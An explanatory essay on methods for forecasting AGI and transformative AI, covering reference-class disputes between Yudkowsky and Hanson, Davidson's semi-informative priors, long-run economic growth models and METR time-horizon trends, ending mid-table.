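The best-known round of the dispute took place in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. An author writing as taw argued that readers should give the Singularity a very low probability. Yudkowsky usually takes that term to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so advances very fast. He recounts in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that taw put the Singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw said such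 beliefs had a 0 percent success rate.

Hanson had used a very different reference class. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, presents history as a series of abrupt transitions between economic eras, each with a drastic increase in growth. In a 2008 post he counted perhaps four such jumps: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If AI belongs in this class, another jump would fit the historical pattern. Hanson extrapolated that after such a jump the economy would double every week or two.

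Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with a new one. To show how easy it is to come up with a class, he offered his own, made up of the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what only evolution had done before. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative.

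He also imagined how people would describe each possible outcome afterward. If a single AI rapidly improved itself, they would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare it to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happened, to the apocalypse foretold in the Book of Daniel. Each class would seem obviously right once people knew the outcome, but that doesn't help a forecaster, who has to choose one beforehand.

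His more important objection concerned what people do with the number once they have it. He thought taw and Hanson were claiming both that their class gave a good estimate and that considering the details of AI would probably make it worse. Evidence for the second claim came from experiments on everyday tasks. In one, people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish 4 days before, but both groups finished about 3 days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished.

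Those students could have improved their forecasts by asking when they had finished last time and ignoring everything else. Yudkowsky argued that this is no reason to ignore arguments about how an AI might improve itself. Essays and self-improving AI are too different for a finding about one to show which evidence to discard about the other.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the discussion. He said he had spent far more effort answering Yudkowsky's arguments than on the growth projection, and had kept discussing the subject long after the 2008 post. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson usually didn't try to end debate, but thought he had in this post, by treating any departure from the estimate as a wish to show off inside knowledge. Another commenter defended Hanson, arguing that Yudkowsky had confused predicting that a certain kind of argument would be weak with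 being unwilling to hear it.

### Yudkowsky's similarity test

Yudkowsky compares a safe use of the outside view to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. As in his later comment under Kokotajlo's post, he requires that the new case differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another, and that similar forces be at work in all of them. A student's next essay passes this test because it differs from the last five about as much as they differ from one another.

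taw's class does badly. Its members range from ancient apocalypses to modern sects, but many of them relied on revelation. The case for the Singularity relies on claims about computers and research, parts of which people can check. That is a larger difference than the one between two prophecies, and it may well affect whether the prediction comes true.

The class of prophecies is more useful as evidence about believers in the Singularity than about whether it will happen. The hopes and fears that attract people to prophecies may also attract them to the Singularity, and if so, their conviction shouldn't count for much. But a forecaster who disregards it still has to look at the rest of the evidence, because even many worthless prophecies of an event, such as a war, don't make it impossible.

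taw's figure of 0 percent also depends on which beliefs go into the class. Someone who predicted in 1800 that machines would remake society was predicting a new world, and was right. Counting even one such person would end the perfect record of failure. If people remember failed predictions of a new world as prophecies and successful ones as foresight about technology, the class will contain only failures however often such predictions succeed.

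By contrast, AI arguably passes the first half of the test for Hanson's class, because the members of that class differ so much from one another. The first was a change in animals' bodies over hundreds of millions of years, and the latest was a change in how people make goods. AI may differ from industry no more than industry differs from the first brains. This shows a weakness in comparing differences, since the test is easiest to pass when the members of a class have little in common, and such a class is a poor basis for prediction.

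The requirement of similar forces rules out such classes. Natural selection drove the growth of brains, while farming spread through human learning and population growth. Any similarity among the forces behind all four jumps must be very abstract, and Hanson would have to show that something at that level determines how fast growth becomes. Yudkowsky called the growth argument interesting but did not accept it because he thought the differences were too large.

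Other readers have questioned whether the class has clear members. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, an earlier post in the dispute, argued that there were many more than four such shifts, starting with the evolution of multicellular life. Another suggested that the next shift might already have happened, with the internet. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, made the opposite complaint about a related model of growth. He saw only two transitions in human history and asked why anyone should expect them to begin a coherent series. Ege Erdil, a researcher who forecasts AI, replied that nobody can simply assume that present growth will continue forever either. Anyone who forecasts future transitions needs some model, and a forecaster who rejects the one with jumps has to defend another.

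Yudkowsky's own reference class is no better than Hanson's. It has only two members, which differ enormously, and he presented it as part of a kind of argument he didn't want to have. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that this would yield only vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly.

The test also needs a way to measure difference, and the two men used different ones. AI and the industrial revolution might be similar in their effect on economic growth, but they are very different in how they work, because steam engines did not design better steam engines. Yudkowsky refers to his "own similarity metric" and does not claim that others must share it. His test is therefore better for identifying a bad reference class than for settling a dispute between people who disagree about which features matter.

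Hanson suggested making progress by examining those features directly. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. More outside views use surface features that are widely known to be useful, such as growth rates, while more inside ones use concepts about internal workings, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and longer chains of inference. He wanted both sides to say what their concepts leave out and to compare how well such concepts had worked for others. Yudkowsky didn't object, but he preferred to drop the labels, list the underlying events, and ask how much they reveal about AI. He thought the inference from farming to self-improving AI looked weak by that standard.

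One forecaster can get very different impressions from different classes. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compared the current AI boom with earlier ones that had faded, and thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. This is consistent with his work on growth, because the earlier booms bear on when AI will arrive, while the growth jumps bear on how fast the economy might grow once it does. The phrase "the outside view of AI" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker names both a class and a question.

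### Starting with several classes

Forecasters can avoid reference class tennis by writing down every class they find plausible and comparing the estimates, instead of each insisting on a single class. If three classes give an event a 9, 10 and 12 percent chance, the choice hardly matters. If they give 2, 10 and 50 percent, the estimate depends mostly on which class is chosen, and anyone who reports just one of those numbers is hiding the main source of uncertainty. The choice matters that much for the nuclear waste store, so its planner has to find out why nuclear projects are so expensive and whether the same causes will apply to the store.

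Taw's reference class and Yudkowsky's parody put the probability of the Singularity near opposite ends of the scale. Such a wide spread is little help in choosing a probability, but it is a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction. Someone who is almost sure that AI will transform the world, or almost sure that it won't, needs evidence from outside these classes.

The spread of estimates across reference classes covers only the classes that somebody thought of, and the true probability may lie outside it. A forecaster can also stretch the spread by adding a silly class or shrink it by listing three versions of the same one. *The Outside View isn't magic* calls the planning fallacy an almost perfect example of the outside view's strength, but even for ordinary projects the forecaster has to find a suitable class.

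A base rate can also be a starting point that forecasters then adjust. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on Tetlock's work with superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments), illustrates how they might estimate the chance of another war between North and South Korea. About 50 years had passed since they last fought, so the chance per decade shouldn't be more than about 20 percent. North Korea has fewer foreign allies than it once did and may be less likely to start a war, which lowers the estimate to perhaps 15 percent.

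The essay then gives another way to reach an answer. The two countries have about two international incidents a year, and almost none end in war. The new reference class is made up of incidents instead of decades, and the forecaster finds it only by thinking about how a war would begin. Tetlock himself, in *Interview with Prof Tetlock on epistemic modesty, predicting catastrophic risks, AI*, says that the division between the inside and outside view is "blurry on close inspection".

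In the Korean example, the 20 percent figure gives critics something definite to dispute. They can question the count of years, or argue that the loss of allies makes North Korea more desperate and war more likely. Critics can dispute an estimate from taw's class in the same way if its user treats it as a starting point. A forecaster who starts near zero because past prophecies failed should be able to name evidence that would raise the estimate, such as AI systems doing more and more of the research needed to improve them, and one who starts with Hanson's growth jumps should be able to name evidence that would lower it, such as capable AI spreading through the economy for years without speeding up growth.

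## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and they have failed every year. Dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero, which can't be right, since the same calculation would have given zero for powered flight in 1902 and a Moon landing in 1968. Forecasters need a way to get a probability above zero from a record of only failures, and a well-known one comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

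### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. He put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is. Before the first attempt, all values of p between 0 and 1 count as equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the forecaster multiplies the weight on each value of p by that amount. After 64 failures, a p of 0.5 has practically no weight left, while a p of 0.01 keeps about half of its weight. The chance of success next time is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

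∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

A forecaster gets the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then calculating the share of successes.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried this rule on AGI, adding the condition that it must cost no more than a human doing the same work. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Counting every year from 1957 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives n = 64, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is the product of 16 yearly chances of failure, in which nearly everything cancels:

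65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That leaves 1 − 65/81, or about 20 percent, for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this number because the rule starts too high. With no failures yet, it gives 1/2. By this rule, the people at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected an even chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and anyone could have known that then. The 64 failures since have lowered the forecast, but it would be lower still if it had started at a sensible level.

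The early predictions also depend on how long an attempt lasts. If each attempt takes two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83 percent, and if each takes a month, it is 99 percent, although nothing about AI has changed. (By 2020 this hardly matters any more. Monthly attempts also give about 20 percent by 2036.)

Davidson finds the same fault in the popular rule of thumb that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Someone who applied the rule to a month-old building would expect the building to come down in about a month, because the rule leaves out what people know about how long buildings stand.

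### Four inputs

Davidson's solution keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or takes for granted:

- the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success on the first attempt
- the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how slowly the forecaster moves away from f as failures accumulate
- the start date, before which failure to build AGI says little about later attempts
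- the definition of a trial, such as one calendar year

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

v / (v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where f = 1/2 and v = 1. The formula is also the previous section's compromise between broad and narrow reference classes, where the narrow class has no successes, the broad class has a success rate of f, and we assume v/f earlier cases. Choosing f = 1/300 and v = 1 is equivalent to assuming 300 earlier years of effort, one of which produced AGI.

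Those are Davidson's preferred values when a trial is a calendar year. After 64 failures, they give a 1/364 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent, about a fifth of Laplace's answer. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1).

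Using one virtual success also makes f easy to interpret. If f is 1/300, the chance of success within the first 299 trials is 50 percent, so a forecaster who picks 1/300 is saying that in 1956 AGI looked about as likely to arrive within three centuries as to take longer.

Davidson chose v by considering how much a forecaster's estimate would change after a long run of failures. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 years of failure. With v = 0.1 the yearly chance falls to 1/1,100, which he thinks is an overreaction. With v = 10 it falls only to 1/110, which he thinks is too small a change, because 100 straight failures had only about a 37 percent chance of happening. With v = 1 it falls to 1/200, which he finds about right. Two of his reviewers, Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, linked v to reference classes, saying it should be smaller the more the plausible classes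 for AGI differ in difficulty.

The number of virtual successes makes little difference here. If f is 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is 3.6 percent with half a virtual success and 5.1 percent with ten.

The start date has only a modest effect on the forecast if early years count for less than recent ones. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting those nearly 7,000 years of failure equally would cut the forecast from 4.2 to 0.22 percent. Because a year in the Bronze Age was a worse chance to invent AGI than 2020, Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. This shrinks the period before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years and gives a forecast of about 3 percent. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may use, gives 4.8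 percent.

Davidson concludes from these small differences that the long record of failure is a weak reason to think AGI is far off, though skeptics commonly cite it. A forecaster who ignored all 64 failures and kept the yearly chance at 1/300 would get 5.2 percent by 2036, and counting the failures only lowers that to 4.2 percent. Lowering the forecast to 1 percent requires an f of about 1/1,500. A skeptic at 1 percent therefore has to defend, on grounds other than the failures, the belief that AGI would probably take more than a thousand years from when research began.

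### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Nearly everything therefore depends on f, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Implied f | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
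| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history, adjusted for the pace of technological progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Each open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution per year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

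These figures depend heavily on judgment, including the one from the class Davidson trusts most. Taken at face value, that class's median of 75 years would make f about 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 10 percent. Davidson's cautious estimate is much lower. He settled on a 25 percent chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to an f of 1/300, because his list contains only projects that succeeded and because AGI may be harder than most of them. Nobody counted the failed projects, so the size of the correction for them is a guess.

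The high-impact technologies serve as a check on the others. If f were large, applying the same method to every ambitious technology now under development would predict far more world-changing inventions each decade than have occurred. Davidson thinks the check is sound in principle but gives very little weight to the exact numbers.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least, a common trade-off between sample size and similarity. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak but hopes that together they will narrow the range. He favors an f between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

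| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% |

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and hard business problems. Another was the gap between the first idea for a technology and a working version, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson was not sure what values of f these classes would give. In a rough calculation, even the two examples from the last class give very different forecasts. Computers took about a century, and a median wait of that length makes f about 1/100 and the forecast 8.9 percent. Flight took more than two thousand years, which makes f about 1/2000 and the forecast less than 0.8 percent.

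The research group Epoch AI summarized the method for a wider audience in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). The summary rightly treats the choice of classes and the adjustments for effort described below as among the most important parts of the method. It mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, f, as 4 percent. That is roughly his result for 2036, and using it as f would raise that result to about 15 percent.

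### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for research, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's alternative is to count a trial each time the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI grows by 1 percent. He justifies this with a standard economic model of research:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and Davidson assumes it is below 1, as studies of past research suggest. If each 1 percent improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years.

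This version needs its own first-trial probability, which Davidson derives from the calendar-year probability. He assumes that f = 1/300 suits a field growing at a normal rate, which he takes to be 4.3 percent a year because the effective number of American researchers grew that fast between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11 percent, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers.

At those rates, each calendar year of AI research contains about 2.5 normal years of progress. The 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The formula for one virtual success then gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent. Faster growth adds both past failures and future opportunities, but when f is small, the extra opportunities raise the total chance more than the extra failures lower it.

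Estimates of the growth of AI research in Davidson's sources range from 3 to 21 percent a year, and the forecast rises from 3.2 to 11 percent across that range.

He also tried counting a trial whenever the computing power ("compute") used to develop the largest AI system grows by 1 percent. To set the first-trial probability, he needed to estimate how much growth in compute was equivalent to a given growth in research. An OpenAI study had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings. Total AI researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute.

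In 2020 the largest system was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that developers would by then spend either $100 million or $100 billion on a single training run, enough for about 2,000 or 2 million times as much compute as GPT-3 used. With f at 1/300 for calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 percent at the lower figure and 13 percent at the higher.

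Davidson's central estimate for compute is higher still, at 15 percent, because he averaged these results with others based on how much computation a human brain does in a lifetime and how much evolution needed to produce one. Some of those versions start counting failures only recently, so they include very few. Davidson acknowledges that using the brain and evolution departs somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. This part of the estimate is closer to an inside view because it relies on a theory of what AGI requires.

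### From several answers to 8 percent

Davidson combined the versions by giving each a starting weight, including some weight on AGI being impossible, and then updating the weights to reflect that no one had built AGI by 2020. Suppose AGI had a 75 percent chance of arriving by then under one version and a 50 percent chance under another. The chance of no AGI by 2020 was then 25 percent under the first and 50 percent under the second, so if both began with equal weight, the first ends with one third and the second with two thirds.

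| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
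| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition. The inputs he considers reasonable give a range from 1 to 18 percent, and he expects others using the method to get different results. His central estimate is about twice the calendar-year result because of how quickly he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to increase.

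When a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, raising f can lower the estimated chance of AGI. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent belief that AGI is impossible and treats each calendar year as a trial. If f is 1/100, the failures up to 2020 raise that belief to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent. If f is 1/10, the same failures would be so unlikely if AGI were possible that the belief rises to 67 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9 percent. Davidson considers such large swings a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

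### The same forecast at the end of 2026

These figures all assume only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. If nobody has built it by the end of 2026 either, the calendar-year version counts 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6 percent.

Most of the drop from 4.2 percent comes from the shorter forecast period, so comparing equal periods is more informative. At the end of 2020, the method gave a 2.7 percent chance of AGI within ten years, and at the end of 2026 it gives 2.6 percent. The ten-year forecast fell slightly even though AI systems improved enormously in between, because the only new input to the calculation was six more years without AGI.

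Davidson designed the method around an imagined person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, giving the amount of research effort and computing power and whether AGI exists yet. This person couldn't tell a world where AI systems do half of all office work from one where they can barely play checkers. The researcher-year and compute versions of the method would reflect faster growth in effort, but not what the effort produced.

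In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, since AI systems were still far from running a company or conducting scientific research. He suggested correcting for this by ruling out the years in which AGI seemed impossible. Ruling out the years through 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. But the same omission can also make a forecast too low. As AI systems take over more of the tasks on his list, there is more reason to raise the estimate than to lower it, but the method has no input for that progress.

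### Objections and replies

The method gives AGI its highest chance in the first year, but AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, when researchers had something to build on. Davidson concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. To see how much this matters, he modeled AGI as several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, and kept the chance of completing them all within a century at 25 percent. This moves probability from earlier years to later ones, which raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Requiring researchers to complete the achievements in order had a similar but stronger effect. After about 50 years, the yearly chances in the sequential model were within a factor of two of the original ones.

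One critic argued that AI research has no clear first trial to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Davidson estimates the chance of success within several decades and works backward to f, rather than estimating the chance of success in 1957 directly. If the chance in the first 20 years is 10 percent, for example, defining a trial as a month instead of a year makes almost no difference, because the larger number of trials comes with a smaller f.

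Others might worry that the method would give a decent chance to almost anything, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different, because alchemists began much earlier, hardly anyone looks for the stone now, and most experts think that AGI, unlike the stone, is possible in principle. The reply works for extreme cases, but he admits that his judgments may not pick up smaller differences. If someone made the definition of AGI slightly easier to meet, he might well choose the same f.

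An academic reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability distribution at all. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both put the chance of heads at one half. Davidson's inputs can express part of the difference between them. The first person has a very large v and will barely change their estimate after ten tails in a row, while the second has a small v and will change it a lot. But a forecaster who reports only "8 percent" leaves this difference out. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent better reflects how little anyone knows.

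Hanson, who had his own reference class for the Singularity, also reviewed Davidson's report before publication. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which set out their assumptions and conclusions at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. Readers of Davidson's report do have to dig for some important assumptions, such as the 4.3 percent growth rate for a normal research field. Replacing it with 8.6 percent, the high end for the individual fields Davidson looked at, cuts the researcher-year result from 8 to 5.1 percent. Davidson did publish an online tool that lets readers change the inputs.

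The most serious limitation is still the missing evidence about progress, which could change the estimate substantially, as the model with several achievements shows. In its ordinary form, that model assumes the forecaster knows only that at least one achievement is missing. Suppose instead that the forecaster knows exactly how many are missing and applies Laplace's generous rule to each separately. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20 percent if one is missing, 4 percent if two are, and 0.8 percent if three are. These figures assume that the remaining problems are independent, which they may not be, since a single advance could solve several at once. Even so, finding out how many problems remain could affect the estimate more than any choice of v or start date.

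Davidson thinks that if people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, they should usually extrapolate from that instead of using his method. His example is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which grew steadily enough for decades that a forecaster could predict when it would pass a given level.

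## Extrapolating trends

Trend extrapolation relies on historical data, as an outside view does, and a forecaster can do it without a theory of what produced the data. But a single series is one case, however many points it has, so it doesn't show how often such trends continue. The forecaster also has to decide which series to extend, how far back to start, and what value counts as the arrival of transformative AI, and those decisions depend on beliefs about causes. Someone who fits a line to AI progress since 2024, for instance, assumes that whatever changed around then will last.

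### Growth in jumps

The longest series that forecasters of transformative AI have extrapolated is the size of the world economy. They use it to ask when another change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution might come.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred early world output from population. Hanson replaced the prehistoric figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points over two million years. He then described history as a few exponential curves, each with a constant doubling time, and joined neighboring curves with this formula:

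output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old way of producing things, y is the new one, and a sets how abruptly the new one takes over. When a is 1, the two add together. A large a makes the switch sudden, and a value near zero makes it very slow.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

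The last row looks odd because the economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the world was still partway through a slow transition from farming to industry, and growth had further to rise.

To forecast the next mode, he assumed that its jump in speed would resemble the earlier ones. Farming grew about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hunting grew about 160 times as fast as animal brains had before humans. Dividing 6.3 years by those ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

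The date was much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of the economy as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with the growth of brains gives 2072. Hanson also counted doublings of each mode's own output, instead of the whole economy's, and got 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a transition was likely within a century. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, he was more cautious, writing that the evidence only "weakly" suggests that a new mode might appear.

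Hanson also fit a simpler version that adds up four exponential curves. It matches history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent, but its prediction for the next doubling time ranges from about three weeks to four years. When he gave both versions only the data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the one he preferred predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

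His preferred version has done poorly since then too. By a rough calculation, it implies that the economy should have been doubling about every 13 years around 2010, but the doubling that began in 2000 took 19 years. That doesn't rule out another jump, but it weakens the case for using this curve to predict one.

### Growth as a single accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with one equation, which in simplified form is:

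growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy tends to grow faster, which makes sense if more people have more ideas and everyone can copy them.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55 using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At that value, and without δ and the shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. A doubling that took 19 years is followed by doublings of 13, 9 and 6 years, and so on. The infinitely many doublings after the first take only about 41 years in total, after which output is infinite.

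Roodman's preferred fit gives a median date of 2047 for this "explosion", sooner than the 41 years would suggest because the fitted curve implies faster growth than the world has recently had. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model also gives an even chance of a less extreme milestone, growth of at least 30 percent a year, by 2043.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics, but he thinks the economy might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse, for instance by exhausting the resources it depends on.

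The date moves a good deal with the choice of data:

| Data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's series since 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
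| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Adding the data from 2001 to 2019 to the preferred series moved the projected explosion from 2031 to 2047, so the date came only 3 years closer over 19 years. Roodman's own checks also show that growth since 1960 has repeatedly fallen below the model's predictions, while growth during the first century of the industrial revolution exceeded them.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fit a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date is now weeks away, and the forecast is about to fail. Population growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year by the time Roodman wrote.

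The curve failed because the process driving growth changed. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then birth rates fell in rich countries, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain both the 10,000 years of acceleration and the 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. On this account, AI that could replace human workers might restart the loop, since people could use extra output to build more of it. The trend would then resume, but that prediction depends on a causal claim about AI, and the growth data don't show whether such AI is possible.

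### Is the long acceleration real?

Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration to extrapolate. His review of the evidence on premodern growth, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traces one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-time change from farming to industrial societies fits the evidence at least as well as millennia of accelerating growth. When he estimated B from population data up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero.

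In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but argued that they matter less than Garfinkel thought. If the economy grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have expanded it about 13,000-fold. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. However, this argument depends heavily on the estimate of the economy's size in year 0. If the economy only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is quite possible and requires no acceleration. A 50 percent error in the estimate of the Roman-era population is enough to account for the difference between the two results.

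Christiano still favored continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than a series of separate growth modes, and because the modes poorly fit the data after 1500, which are better than the earlier data. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that simplicity shouldn't be the basis for choosing between the models, and that the exact shape of growth after 1500 is uncertain too.

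In the same discussion, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. Any B above zero eventually produces an explosion, so rejecting a value of 1 doesn't rule one out. Roodman also granted that growth may come in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over. He didn't think this made Hanson's version less extreme, since after a jump to a doubling time of days, the next jump could follow within days.

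Other economists read modern data as evidence of a much slower pattern. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain, and most growth models assume that it rises by a steady percentage. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that it rises by a steady amount instead. A productivity index that goes from 100 to 102 in one year would later go from 200 to 202, which is half the percentage growth. The yearly amount did increase around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across countries and periods, and reports that professional forecasts also match it. This doesn't directly contradict Roodman, because productivity isn't the same as total output, but it does mean that a forecaster can fit the past with curves that slow down, hold steady or explode.

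The record of long-run growth therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the dates extrapolated from it suggest. Growth rates have changed enormously before, which is a good reason not to treat today's rate as permanent. Christiano summarized his own conclusion from the record as "maybe, maybe not", and said this led him to look at what was happening in technology.

### Time horizons

The best-known data series on AI itself comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do unaided. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, runs AI models on the tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on the curve is 50 percent. The tasks mostly involve software engineering and research.

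METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period, every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

The choice among these windows can move a forecast by years. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon from there takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. Reaching a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes 7.4 doublings.

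| Window | Doubling time | From 12 to 167 hours | From 12 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
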